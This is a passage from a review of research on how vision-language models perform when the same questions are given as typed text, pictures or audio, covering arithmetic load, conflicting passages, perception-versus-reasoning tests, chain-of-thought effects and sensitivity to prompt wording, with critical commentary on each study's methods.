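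Misreading explains little of the disagreement. Averaged over the four tests, agreement fell by at most 1.6 points for any model when the questions it had transcribed imperfectly were included. However, a model that transcribes a question correctly could still misread it when answering, because it may read more carefully when transcribing is its only task.

### Multiplication with typed, pictured and spoken numbers

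Arithmetic is well suited to comparing text with pictures. Each problem has one right answer and known steps for reaching it, and testers can generate as many new problems as they like at any difficulty. Word problems also test whether the model understood the story, which makes an error harder to trace.

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as pictures and, for models that accept it, as audio. They also wrote the numbers as words, in both text and pictures. They built the numbers from templates that set how many digits each has and which digits are zero, because zeros reduce the work. Multiplying 400 by 300 takes one product of non-zero digits, while multiplying 47 by 36 takes four.

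To express difficulty as a single number, they define the arithmetic load as

$$C = d_{\text{total}} \times d_{\text{non-zero}}$$

where $d_{\text{total}}$ is the number of digits in both numbers together and $d_{\text{non-zero}}$ is how many of them are not zero. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 6 × 2 = 12 for 400 × 300. It is only a rough guide to the work involved, since it ignores carrying, but measures that count carries predicted accuracy little better.

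Balter and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model and format:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 C)}}$$

The curve passes through 50% at a load of $C = -\beta_0/\beta_1$, which the following table gives. A higher number means that the model could handle harder problems.

| Load at 50% accuracy | Typed digits | Pictured digits | Typed words | Pictured words | Audio |
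|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| **Qwen3-VL-30B** | 51.3 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.6 | – |
| **Qwen3-VL-235B** | 74.2 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.3 | – |
| **GPT-4o** | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 68.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 60.6 | – |
| **Grok 4.20** | 69.9 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 50.8 | – |

Without zeros, the load is 49 for a four-digit number times a three-digit one, and 64 for two four-digit numbers. The first four models therefore reach 50% at about the same difficulty in every format. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 do worse with pictured words. For two four-digit numbers without zeros, Grok's curves give 67% with typed digits and 24% with pictured words.

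Balter and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with calculation, not perception. Their abstract reports over 99% accuracy on matched perception checks, but the paper doesn't break this down by model or format, so it is unclear whether Grok read the pictured words that well. If the 99% is accuracy per digit, which is also unclear, a model would read all eight digits of a four-by-four problem correctly only about 92% of the time. The similar curves also don't show that a model got the same problems right in each format. The paired problems would make that easy to check, but the paper doesn't report agreement between formats.

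Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in any format up to a load of 100. In a further test, it began to fail at a load of around 360, which is the load of a problem such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. It wrote at least ten times as much output as the other models, so the amount of working a model writes out may explain much of the difference.

### Which method does the model lean towards?

Balter and colleagues also tried to find out how the models multiply. They compared three methods: working digit by digit in columns, splitting a number into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 plus 7 × 36), and rounding then correcting (49 × 51 as 50² − 1).

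Their forced-completion test doesn't ask the model to solve anything. It places a ready-made opening after the problem, such as "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts", and measures how strongly the model expected those words. This takes only a forward pass, a single run of the model over a fixed text that generates nothing and changes no weights. If the opening has $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $c$ is the problem, the loss is

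$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss means that the model assigned the words a higher probability. Balter and colleagues subtract the loss for a neutral opening ("Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step") from the loss for the method's opening, so a negative number means that the method's opening had the lower loss. The test needs token probabilities, so it could be run only on the two Qwen models.

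| Loss relative to neutral opening | Splitting | Rounding | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-30B, typed** | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| **Qwen3-VL-30B, pictured** | +0.92 | +1.65 | +0.98 |
| **Qwen3-VL-235B, typed** | +1.47 | +1.88 | +2.34 |
| **Qwen3-VL-235B, pictured** | +1.46 | +2.21 | +2.27 |

Splitting has the lowest loss of the three methods in every row, though for the smaller model the margin is only about 0.06. This is weak evidence that the models multiply by splitting. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how probable an opening is under the model, not which procedure the model follows. The smaller model's loss for the typed neutral opening is 7.53, or a probability of about 1 in 1,900 per token, so the test compares openings that the model would hardly ever write.

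The researchers reworded the openings to check that the results don't depend on particular phrases. Across the wordings, the preferred method matched the one the problem was designed for on 28% to 34% of problems. They take this stability as a good sign, but choosing among three methods at random would also give a stable share, about 33%.

A second version compares a correct intermediate step with a plausible wrong one. Qwen3-VL-235B always rated the correct step as more likely in both formats, but the average margin fell from 0.88 for typed problems to 0.28 for problems shown as pictures. Checking only which step was rated higher would have shown no difference between the formats.

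### When a passage contradicts what the model remembers

Format can also affect whether a model switches to an answer given in a passage. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* first tests each model on a question five times without any evidence, and keeps the question only if all five answers agree. This establishes the model's answer from memory. The model then receives a passage that supports a different answer, either as typed text or as a picture of that text. It counts as following the passage only if it gives the passage's answer in all three tries.

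If $E_I$ is the share of questions on which the model follows the pictured passage and $E_T$ the share for the typed one, the gap is

$$G = \frac{E_I - E_T}{E_I + E_T} \times 100$$

Positive values mean that the model follows pictures more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, +42.9 on ConflictQA, a set with specially written contradictory passages. That works out to following about 53% of pictured passages and 21% of typed ones. GPT-5.4 had a gap of +15.3 on the same set. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a real passage with another name, Claude's gap was +22.6 and GPT-5.4's was +3.8. GPT-4o had a gap of +9.8 on ConflictQA and −14.7 on NQ-Swap. Most of the open models had gaps close to zero, but the LLaVA models followed typed passages more on both sets.

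This differs from the preference for text over photographs that Deng and colleagues found in some models. A photograph and a caption contain different kinds of evidence, but here the picture contains the same words as the text.

In a second test, the model receives a typed passage and a pictured one that support different answers, both contrary to its memory. The order of the passages matters a great deal. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69.0 when the picture came first and +73.8 when the text came first, so it mostly followed whichever came last. Reversing the order flipped the sign of the gap for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. In either order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture more often, and the LLaVA models followed the text more often. A tester who tried only one order could easily mistake a tendency to follow the last passage for a preference for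 pictures or text.

Changes to the look of the whole picture, such as red text or a yellow background, had little effect. Applying the same colors only to the words that contained the answer shifted the preference much more. Highlighting marks which words matter, so the comparison is no longer between identical content. The paper treats it as a diagnostic because highlighting the answer requires already knowing it.

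A similar effect may explain why models answered better when the one useful passage among ten was a picture and the others were typed. With that passage in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.59 points on a text-overlap score. The passage stood out as the only picture in the prompt, which may have made it easier to find. Presenting a useless passage as the picture instead would show whether the format itself helps.

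The models could read the pictures. Three open models transcribed them with an average overlap of at least 98% with the original passages, though they could still have occasionally misread a name that the answer depended on.

How the software prepares a picture also made a difference. When the researchers cut and resized pictures for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, without changing Qwen's weights, its gap on NQ-Swap went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The paper doesn't report whether Qwen could still transcribe the passages afterward, so poorer reading might explain the drop.

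### Does a format gap show a reasoning limit?

A model that solves a typed problem but fails the pictured one may just be unable to read the picture. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it most. Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font, but they tried different fonts and focused on questions that the models had transcribed correctly. Low resolution can also make text harder for a model to read. At 50 dots per inch, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 57.4% of questions perfectly, and its answers matched those it gave to the typed versions on 53.6%. At 200 dots per inch, the figures were 94.3% and 76.3%. Researchers therefore need to check first that a model can transcribe the questions, using the same rendering as the test.

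The two versions may also differ in layout. When Sun and colleagues had models transcribe pictures of programming tasks and then solve the tasks from the transcriptions, several models scored zero. The transcriptions had probably lost the indentation, which is part of the meaning of Python code. GPT-5.2, however, did better with pictures of real pages, correctly answering 77.3% of questions about scientific papers, compared with 51.9% from typed text. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to the documents that models see in training, but a page also preserves headings and columns that typed text can lose.

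In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used separate text-recognition software to convert pictured questions back into text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.3% on the pictures, 56.0% on the text from the best software, and 59.1% on the original text. The 3.1-point gap between the converted and original text must come from errors or lost layout in the conversion, or from chance, because the model received typed text in both cases. Liu and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that models treat pictured and typed language differently.

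Even when a model can read a picture, it may write out less working before it answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of typed school mathematics problems and 30.7% of pictured ones. It scored 94.8% when it transcribed the pictures first and solved the transcriptions in a separate step, so it could read them well enough. Across the tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for pictured ones, so it seems to have skipped the working when given pictures. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own solutions to typed problems, paired with the pictured versions, and left the vision encoder unchanged. Its accuracy on pictured problems rose to 92.7%, which suggests that the original gap came mostly from how the model responded to pictures and that training could change this.

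Some of their other results suggest that the prompts or the scoring also contributed. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95.1% of the problems when they were typed and 94.9% when the instruction and the problem were both in the picture, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem was in the picture. Poor reading or arithmetic can't explain that drop, because the model solved nearly all the problems when it had to read everything from the picture.

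Format gaps persist in some newer models, but their size depends on the test.

| | Typed | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, VISTA-Bench** | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| **GPT-5.2, VISTA-Bench** | 69.5% | 57.8% |
| **GPT-5.2, VISTA-Bench's text-only knowledge questions** | 83.2% | 70.2% |
| **GPT-5.2, MMLU, in Sun and colleagues' tests** | 92.3% | 90.9% |

In the last two rows, the same model answers questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The gap is 13.0 points in one and 1.4 in the other, so the rendering, the prompt or the model's settings must account for much of the larger gap. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports average drops of 2.5 points on competition mathematics and 7.5 on graduate-level science for a group of larger, more recent models. In its tests of other models, forcing the pictures to be square widened the gap.

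When a model solves a problem as text but not as a picture, that is some evidence against a general reasoning limit, which should appear in every format the model can read. The multiplication results come closer to that pattern, since accuracy falls with load whether the numbers are typed, pictured or spoken. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored perfectly up to a load of 100, which shows that the limit applied to particular models and settings, not to VLMs in general.

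## Which step fails: seeing, knowing or inferring?

When a model solves a problem given as text but fails the same problem given as a picture, the difference doesn't show which step failed. The model may have misread the picture, lacked a fact, or drawn the wrong conclusion from what it saw and knew. Testers try to separate these causes by supplying whatever might be missing and checking whether the answer improves.

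Suppose a model wrongly answers the question "Was this building finished before the Eiffel Tower?" If adding the building's name corrects the answer, the model probably hadn't recognised the building. If the model also needs the two completion dates, it lacked that knowledge. If it still fails with both dates in the prompt, it can't compare them. In general, a description supplies what the model should have seen, a fact supplies what it should have known, and an intermediate step supplies part of what it should have inferred.

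### How much a description could help

Suppose a model sees correctly 80% of the time and then infers correctly 70% of the time. If a right answer needs both, the model scores 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Giving it a perfect description of the picture removes the seeing errors and raises the score to 70%. The following table shows 100 questions, with the second row giving what the model would infer if someone corrected its view of the picture.

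| | Infers correctly | Infers wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees correctly** | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| **Sees wrongly** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The description corrects 14 of the 44 wrong answers. Another 6 also involve a misread picture but stay wrong because the model would also infer badly. Seeing accounts for 32% of the errors if testers count only those the description corrects, and 45% if they count every misread picture. Researchers who attribute a percentage of errors to one step have to choose between these counts, and the choice can change which step looks worst.

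The figure of 70% assumes that the model infers as well on the pictures it misreads as on the others. But a crowded diagram may be hard both to read and to reason about. If the model could infer correctly on only 40% of the misread pictures, the description would correct 8 answers and the score would rise to 64% instead of 70%.

The calculation also leaves out lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guessed whenever a step failed would score 67% without the description and 77.5% with it, a gain of 10.5 points instead of 14.

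A description can also supply part of the inference. If the question is whether the largest object is red, the description "the largest object is a red cube" already contains the answer. Even a neutral list of objects helps, because the model can count lines of text instead of objects in a cluttered scene. So the gain from a description can overstate how badly the model sees.

### Replacing the picture with words

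Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, using two sets of computer-generated pictures. CLEVR shows simple geometric solids, and PTR shows more complex objects made of several parts. The data behind each picture list every object and its properties, so the researchers could produce complete written descriptions automatically. The questions need very little knowledge of the world.

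Flan-T5, a language model given the descriptions, was about 18% more accurate on PTR and 6–7% more accurate on CLEVR than BLIP-2, a VLM built on Flan-T5 and given the pictures. GPT-4 with descriptions beat GPT-4V with pictures by about 17% on CLEVR. With neither a picture nor a description, accuracy was 36.85% on CLEVR and 10.16% on PTR, close to the chance levels of 36.86% and 8.03%, so the wording of the questions didn't reveal the answers.

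Nagar and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on PTR because its objects are harder for the vision encoder. But the type of question also mattered. On CLEVR, descriptions helped most on questions about whether an object exists and what properties it has, which a model can look up in the description. On counting questions, BLIP-2 did better with the picture than Flan-T5 did with the description. So some of the 18% probably reflects how easy the description made the task.

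These results compare separate models, which Sim and colleagues warn against. Nagar and colleagues also gave the VLMs the picture and the description together, which comes closer to comparing the same model under two conditions. The VLMs then did about as well as the language models, so they could use the information once they had it in words. Adding the picture to the description helped only GPT-4V, by about 2%.

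These models date from 2023 or earlier. Krazheva, Markova and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones in *ContextDrift at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning*, using a competition where each school exam question is a single image containing the question text, the answer options and any diagram. They extracted the text with ordinary text-recognition software and added it to the prompt alongside the image.

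With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the transcription raised accuracy on 400 Bulgarian questions from 78.75% to 88.75%. This net gain of 40 questions is significant on McNemar's test, because even if all 400 results had changed, the statistic would be $40^2/400 = 4$, above the threshold of 3.84. On English questions, the gain was at most 7.2 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model that reasons before it answers, showed no consistent benefit. The scores below are from runs with no limit on reasoning, with and without one worked example in the prompt.

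| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Image only | Image and transcription |
|---|---|---|
| **Bulgarian, no example** | 96.25% | 97.00% |
| **Bulgarian, one example** | 97.00% | 96.75% |
| **English, no example** | 78.96% | 80.69% |
| **English, one example** | 80.12% | 78.09% |

The largest of these differences is seven questions out of 347, and the model's answers also vary from run to run. The older model seems to have had trouble reading the words, while the newer one either read them well enough or made mistakes that a transcription couldn't fix. A transcription also leaves out figures, but only 59 of the Bulgarian questions and 91 of the English ones had one.

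Allowing more thinking tokens made a much larger difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Krazheva and colleagues capped its thinking at 1,024 tokens, it scored 57.92% on the English questions without a transcription. With a cap of 8,192, it scored 78.96%. Removing the cap did not change the overall score, although biology fell from 85% to 79% (about three questions) and chemistry from 59% to 55%. The gain from the higher cap suggests that inferring is the weaker step, but it is not conclusive, because a model can also use extra tokens to describe and reread the picture.

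### Supplying a missing fact

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested knowledge by rewriting picture questions so that they no longer needed the picture. A question about when "this aircraft" first flew, for example, becomes a question about the Airbus A310. They treat a right answer as the product of two steps:

$$\text{right answer} = \text{right perception} \times \text{right answer to the rewritten question}$$

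Each term is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The multiplication is the same as in the invented example, applied to one question at a time.

Jiang and colleagues ran eight open models, with 4.2 to 76 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. On the rewritten questions from ViQuAE, which is about named people, places and things, Phi-3.5 scored 65.8% and the much larger InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 94.7%. On InfoSeek, which asks for finer detail, the same models scored 43.9% and 61.6%. Jiang and colleagues compared the results on the original and rewritten questions and attributed up to 50% of errors to missing world knowledge.

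That figure is a maximum across models and benchmarks, and "knowledge" covers more than facts. One of the benchmarks, MMMU, consists of university exam questions, so a model can fail the rewritten version because it calculates badly. Failing the rewritten question also doesn't show that the model read the picture correctly. In the invented example, the model would fail 30 of the 44 questions even if it read every picture correctly, but it also misread the picture in 6 of those 30.

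Jiang and colleagues then added relevant paragraphs to the prompts, which raised accuracy by an average of 36 points. Phi-3.5 gained over 60 points on ViQuAE. But the researchers found the paragraphs by searching with the rewritten question, which names the subject of the picture, so the paragraphs may have identified the subject as well as supplied the needed fact. Phi-3.5 must have started below 40% to gain that much, and it scored 65.8% when the question named the subject and no paragraph was included. Much of its gain could therefore have come from the name alone. Searching with only the original question and the model's own guess at the subject would be a fairer test of added knowledge.

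### The same fact by name and by picture

A model can recognise a landmark in a photograph and state a fact about it when given its name, yet fail to produce that fact when given only the photograph. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small version of LLaVA correctly answers "1882" when asked in what year Stonehenge was legally protected. When shown a photograph of Stonehenge and asked the same question about "the landmark in the image", it answers "1970".

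To rule out simpler explanations, Ashok and colleagues first checked that each model could identify the subject of the picture. They then combined two kinds of picture with two kinds of question.

| Picture | Question | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **The subject** | Names the subject | Keep the item only if the model answers correctly |
| **No information, such as random pixels** | Refers to the picture | Drop the item if the model answers correctly |
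| **No information** | Names the subject | Measure recall from the name |
| **The subject** | Refers to the picture | Measure recall from the picture |

The first check shows the model knows the fact, and the second removes questions it can guess. The pictures came from standard collections of landmarks, foods and everyday objects. The seven models were three versions of LLaVA, two versions of InstructBLIP, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. On average, they answered 84.70% of the questions correctly from the name and 42.05% from the picture. Every model, including GPT-4o, did much worse with the picture.

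The filtering may widen the gap a little, because it keeps only items that the model answered correctly with the name in the question, which favours the name condition. But accuracy in that condition fell from 100% in the first check to 84.70% when only the picture changed, so much of the selection effect was already gone. The remaining difference of more than 42 points is too large to attribute to filtering.

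A separate test with handwritten digits had the widest gap. The models were right 98.66% of the time when given "5 + 17" in words, but 31.28% of the time when asked for "the digit in the image + 17". Recognising a digit and adding two small numbers are both easy, so the difficulty seems to be doing one after the other. The models had to state the answer directly, so they could not write down the digit or the name of the landmark first. Asking for the landmark's name and then the fact about it would show whether the models can make the connection in two steps.

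### Splitting the facts between pictures and text

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models combine information and concluded that "integration, not perception, is the main barrier to multimodal reasoning". They used four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters that take text, images and speech: Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal.

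Each problem has facts, typed rules and four answer options. For example, from the fact "Erin is friendly" and the rule "Friendly person is purple", the model should conclude that Erin is purple. The researchers presented the facts as typed sentences, simple diagrams or synthetic speech. They varied which form each fact took and how the facts fitted together, with 1,000 problems in each condition. The following table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

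| | Picture only | Text only | Picture, text and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same fact in every form** | 81.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| **Different facts, any one enough** | 86.0% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| **One useful fact among irrelevant ones** | 65.3% | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| **Three facts, all needed** | 73.2% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

(The paper prints the first figure as 91.0%, but the four models' scores average 81.0%.)

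The last row is the best evidence for the conclusion. The models scored 73.2% with all three facts in pictures but 52.0% in the mixed version, even though it had only one fact in a picture and so required less picture reading. Poor hearing doesn't explain the drop either, since they scored 82.4% with all three facts in speech. If the only problem were that some forms are harder to read, the mixed score should fall between the single-form scores.

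The models behind this average differ widely. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 87.5% with pictures alone to 49.9% with the mixture, while Phi-4 hardly changed, from 80.0% to 79.1%. Counting how often a model chose each wrong option could help explain the failures by showing which source it tended to miss. In the published example, Erin is friendly, purple and red, and each wrong option would follow if one of these three facts were false.

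Wang and colleagues also checked recognition separately by asking which of four facts appeared anywhere in the input. Three of the models answered almost perfectly. When those models listed all the facts before receiving the rules and the question, their accuracy rose substantially. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni listed the three facts correctly but credited each to the wrong source. It still reached the right answer, since the question didn't depend on where the facts came from.

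The benefit of listing the facts first fits Sun and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-8B solved far more maths problems shown as images when it transcribed them first. But using two steps doesn't always help much. Lai and Huang's plain two-call version produced only a small gain.

The conclusion that integration matters more than perception is harder to extend beyond these problems. The pictures were simple diagrams, which Wang and colleagues chose to make perception easy. Picking which of four facts appears in a diagram is also easier than reading the diagram unaided. Text alone beat pictures alone by 11 to 29 points, even though neither condition required the model to combine different kinds of input. Some of that gap could come from the model misreading diagrams in ways the recognition test missed because it was too easy.

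Perception looks more important when the pictures are harder to read. In Jo and colleagues' document tests, accuracy rose sharply when the model received the same pages in more detail, although it still had to combine the same facts. Nagar and colleagues' descriptions also helped more with complex objects than with simple solids. Integration can be the main obstacle in a clear diagram while perception is the main obstacle on a dense page, so neither result shows which causes more errors in ordinary use.

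Wang and colleagues also tested models on IsoBench, which presents mathematical functions, graphs and board positions as both text and pictures. The models averaged 58.7% with pictures alone, 66.2% with text alone and 63.6% with both, so adding pictures to the text didn't help on average. Because both forms contain the same information, this check couldn't test whether the models combine different facts.

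### When written reasoning helps

If models have trouble seeing and inferring in one go, asking them to write out their steps should help. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and an instruction such as "think step by step" is usually enough. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied its effects on 12 visual tasks with 22 models. For 14 models without built-in extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they compared direct answers with answers that followed written-out steps. The other eight had been trained to reason at length, and the researchers compared most of these with the models they were built on.

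| Task | Average change with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | +6.1% |
| **Comparing several images** | +4.9% |
| **Science** | +2.9% |
| **Questions needing general knowledge** | −3.3% |
| **Locating an object** | −4.6% |
| **Counting objects** | −4.8% |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to improve, while smaller ones often got worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary or distracting when a task mainly requires looking at the picture. In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a numbered list of seven objects and answered "7", but the picture contained nine. The model counted its list correctly, and further reasoning about the list could not have recovered the two missing objects. When given several images, the models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions, much like the two-step procedure in *Compose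 and Fuse*.

Training a model to reason at length had mixed results. Overall, the five open models in this comparison improved only slightly on their originals, perhaps because their training concentrated on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 24.7% over Gemini 2.0 Flash on algorithm puzzles. Most tasks had only 200 questions, and each model answered each question once, with some randomness, so small differences for a single model mean little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may use written reasoning better.

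Earlier tests also found that step-by-step prompts can hurt. In Nagar and colleagues' 2024 experiments, these prompts helped GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly and made smaller models worse. *The Future of MLLM Prompting is Adaptive* (Mohanty, Parthasarathy and Shahid, 2025) compares seven prompting methods on 13 open models and 24 tasks. Three of the methods give the model no worked examples, one or several. The other four ask for structured thinking: reasoning step by step, recalling a similar problem, writing down relevant knowledge first, or exploring several lines of reasoning.

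No method was best for every task. Given several worked examples, models with more than 10 billion parameters reached up to 96.88% accuracy on writing code. The structured methods often increased hallucination, with rates of up to 75% in models under 4 billion parameters. These figures are extremes, but they fit the losses that Jin and colleagues found in smaller models. Both studies suggest that writing out a step helps only when the model can get that step right.

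Prompting a model to write down relevant knowledge first is also different from supplying that knowledge. The prompt can retrieve a fact the model has already learned, but if the model hasn't learned it, it may generate a made-up one and reason from that.

### Visual and text-only sub-questions

Jin and colleagues divided mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions to find out which part of a problem is hardest. Some of these questions need the picture, such as whether two shapes are similar, while others need only text, such as solving an equation once its numbers are known. A text-only question gives the model the information it should have got from the picture and tests what it does with it.

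The models did about 20% worse on the visual sub-questions than on the text-only ones. Across models, accuracy on the visual sub-questions also correlated more closely with accuracy on the full problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning is the main bottleneck.

They use "visual reasoning" to mean drawing conclusions from what the picture shows, as distinct from perceiving it. When they sorted the models' mistakes by hand, they counted a mistake as a visual reasoning error if the model had seen the content correctly but reasoned wrongly about it. These made up over 80% of the errors on logic problems. The finding is therefore closer to the integration account than the word "visual" might suggest.

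The sub-questions don't cleanly separate perception from reasoning. A visual sub-question requires both, so a wrong answer could come from either. The visual sub-questions may also simply be harder. To show that vision causes the difficulty, a tester would need to ask each one again with a written description in place of the picture. If the gap between visual and other sub-questions closed, the model could do the reasoning but couldn't get the information from the picture.

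The method used to make the sub-questions adds some uncertainty. The model o4-mini wrote them, GPT-4.1 checked them, and people then inspected a sample and judged 93.0% of the mathematics questions and 88.5% of the logic questions to be sound. But the published instructions for checking the text-only questions require that "the probe cannot be answered without analyzing visual content", although a text-only question should be answerable without the image. This may be a copying mistake in the paper. If GPT-4.1 did receive those instructions, it would have tended to reject the most suitable text-only questions.

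### Why a written chain doesn't show which step failed

The first mistake in a model's chain of reasoning may not be the reason its answer is wrong. The chain is part of the model's output and may not accurately record what the model saw, knew and inferred. It may leave out something the answer depends on, or include a mistake that had no effect on the answer.

A puzzle from Jin and colleagues illustrates the problem. A hexagon contains the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9, and the model has to choose the missing one from 0, 9, 8 and 3. When GPT-4o had to answer directly, it chose 3, the right answer. When it reasoned in writing, it tried several patterns and worked out that the missing number was 6, which wasn't an option. It then wrote that the number "turns out to be 8", citing unspecified additional checks, although nothing in its written reasoning led to 8.

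It isn't clear what kind of mistake came first. The number 3 completes three pairs that each add up to ten (6 and 4, 1 and 9, 7 and 3), which is probably the intended pattern. GPT-4o instead treated 6 and 1 as opposite each other, and likewise 4 and 9. If they aren't opposite in the picture, the model misread the layout. Otherwise, it read the layout correctly and chose the wrong rule, but its reasoning chain would look the same.

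It can be just as hard to tell how a model reached a correct answer. When asked whether two tiles in the checker-shadow illusion are the same colour, GPT-4.1 wrote that they appear different, recognised the illusion and correctly answered "yes" because the colours are known to match. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on knowledge of the illusion, even though the question belongs to a perception task. An altered image in which the tiles really differ would test this, much as Vo and colleagues' edited illusions did. A detailed visual description does not prove that the model saw anything either, because models also write such descriptions for pictures they never received.

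Jin and colleagues' title refers to a pattern in the models' reasoning chains. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the picture and where it reconsidered its reasoning. Comments on the picture became less frequent as the chain went on, while comments on the reasoning peaked around the middle. They take this as a sign that models stop checking what they see. But they also told GPT-4.1 to count plain descriptions of the picture as reconsidering it, so a model that sensibly described the picture first and calculated afterwards would show the same decline.

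When mosaics covered essential parts of the pictures, the reasoning models expressed more doubt about both the picture and their reasoning, but they still seldom declined to answer. A model can evidently write "let me double-check the image" without the result of the check affecting its answer.

Changing a step is a better test of whether it matters. In the hexagon puzzle, a tester could state which numbers are opposite each other and let GPT-4o continue. If it then answered 3, it had probably misread the layout the first time. If it still failed, the tester could add that each pair makes ten, leaving only a subtraction. The tester should run each version several times, along with a version containing an irrelevant hint of the same length, because GPT-4o might reach 3 by chance or simply because the prompt had changed.

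## How much of a difference comes from wording and format alone?

A hint can change a model's answer simply because it changes the prompt, whatever the hint contains. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 4 points when a tester puts a misleading caption beside each picture. If replacing "Choose the correct option" with "Select the right answer" also moves accuracy by 4 points, the fall is poor evidence that the captions misled the model. To interpret a paired difference, the tester needs to know how much scores change when only the wording or format changes.

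### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen and colleagues kept each question, its options and its picture the same and wrote the rest of the prompt in 61 different ways. These variations fall into 15 categories, including option labels, grammar, length, personas and threats of penalties. The baseline was the plainest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MVBench, which asks about videos.

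Accuracy differed by up to 15% for some prompts and models. Chance variation between runs can't explain this for the open models, since three runs of each on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 points. The prompt also changed the gap between models. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMStar and the tiny InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0%, a gap of 3.5 points. Their averages over all the prompts except the best and worst tenth were 55.5% and 43.6%, a gap of 11.9 points.

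The changes that mattered most depended on the kind of model. The commercial models did better when the prompt allowed reasoning and worse when it required only a letter. Their accuracy fell most, by about half, when they were told to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details. The open models lost accuracy when the prompt was long, ungrammatical or laid out in a structured format such as JSON, but labels such as "Question:" and "Options:" helped them.

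Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that commercial models are more sensitive to phrasing because their training makes them follow instructions more closely. But some of the prompts change more than the phrasing. One tells the model to be careless, so a model that answers badly is following the instruction. Another includes false evidence, a stated 25% chance that option A is right. The commercial models may therefore be more sensitive to changes in the task, not to harmless rewording.

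*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested models with equivalent medical prompts. Frontier models mostly gave the same answers whatever the wording, while the weaker open models LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro often changed theirs. Their agreement scores were 0.39 and 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

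Older multimodal models could be very sensitive to wording. *Surprisingly Fragile* (Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues, 2025) tested OFASys (2022) and Unified-IO 2 (2023). When a language model paraphrased questions about photographs, Unified-IO 2's score for word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.69 to 0.35. Training on paraphrases made both models less sensitive to rewording. But some paraphrases changed the meaning of the question, so a different answer wasn't always a mistake. For example, "What is the person holding?" became "what is the person's grip?"

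### Letters, brackets and commas

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, varying only the layout of the answer options in visual question answering (VQA). The labels were capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers or Roman numerals, marked off by a colon, a dot, a closing bracket or a pair of brackets. Line breaks, commas or semicolons separated the options. They ran the resulting 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats on seven open models and five benchmarks.

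This table shows how much accuracy differed from each model's average on a benchmark, averaged over formats that share a feature, such as numbered options.

| | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5** | 59 points | 20 points |
| **LLaVA-1.5** | 48 points | 28 points |
| **LLaVA-OneVision** | 18 points | 11 points |
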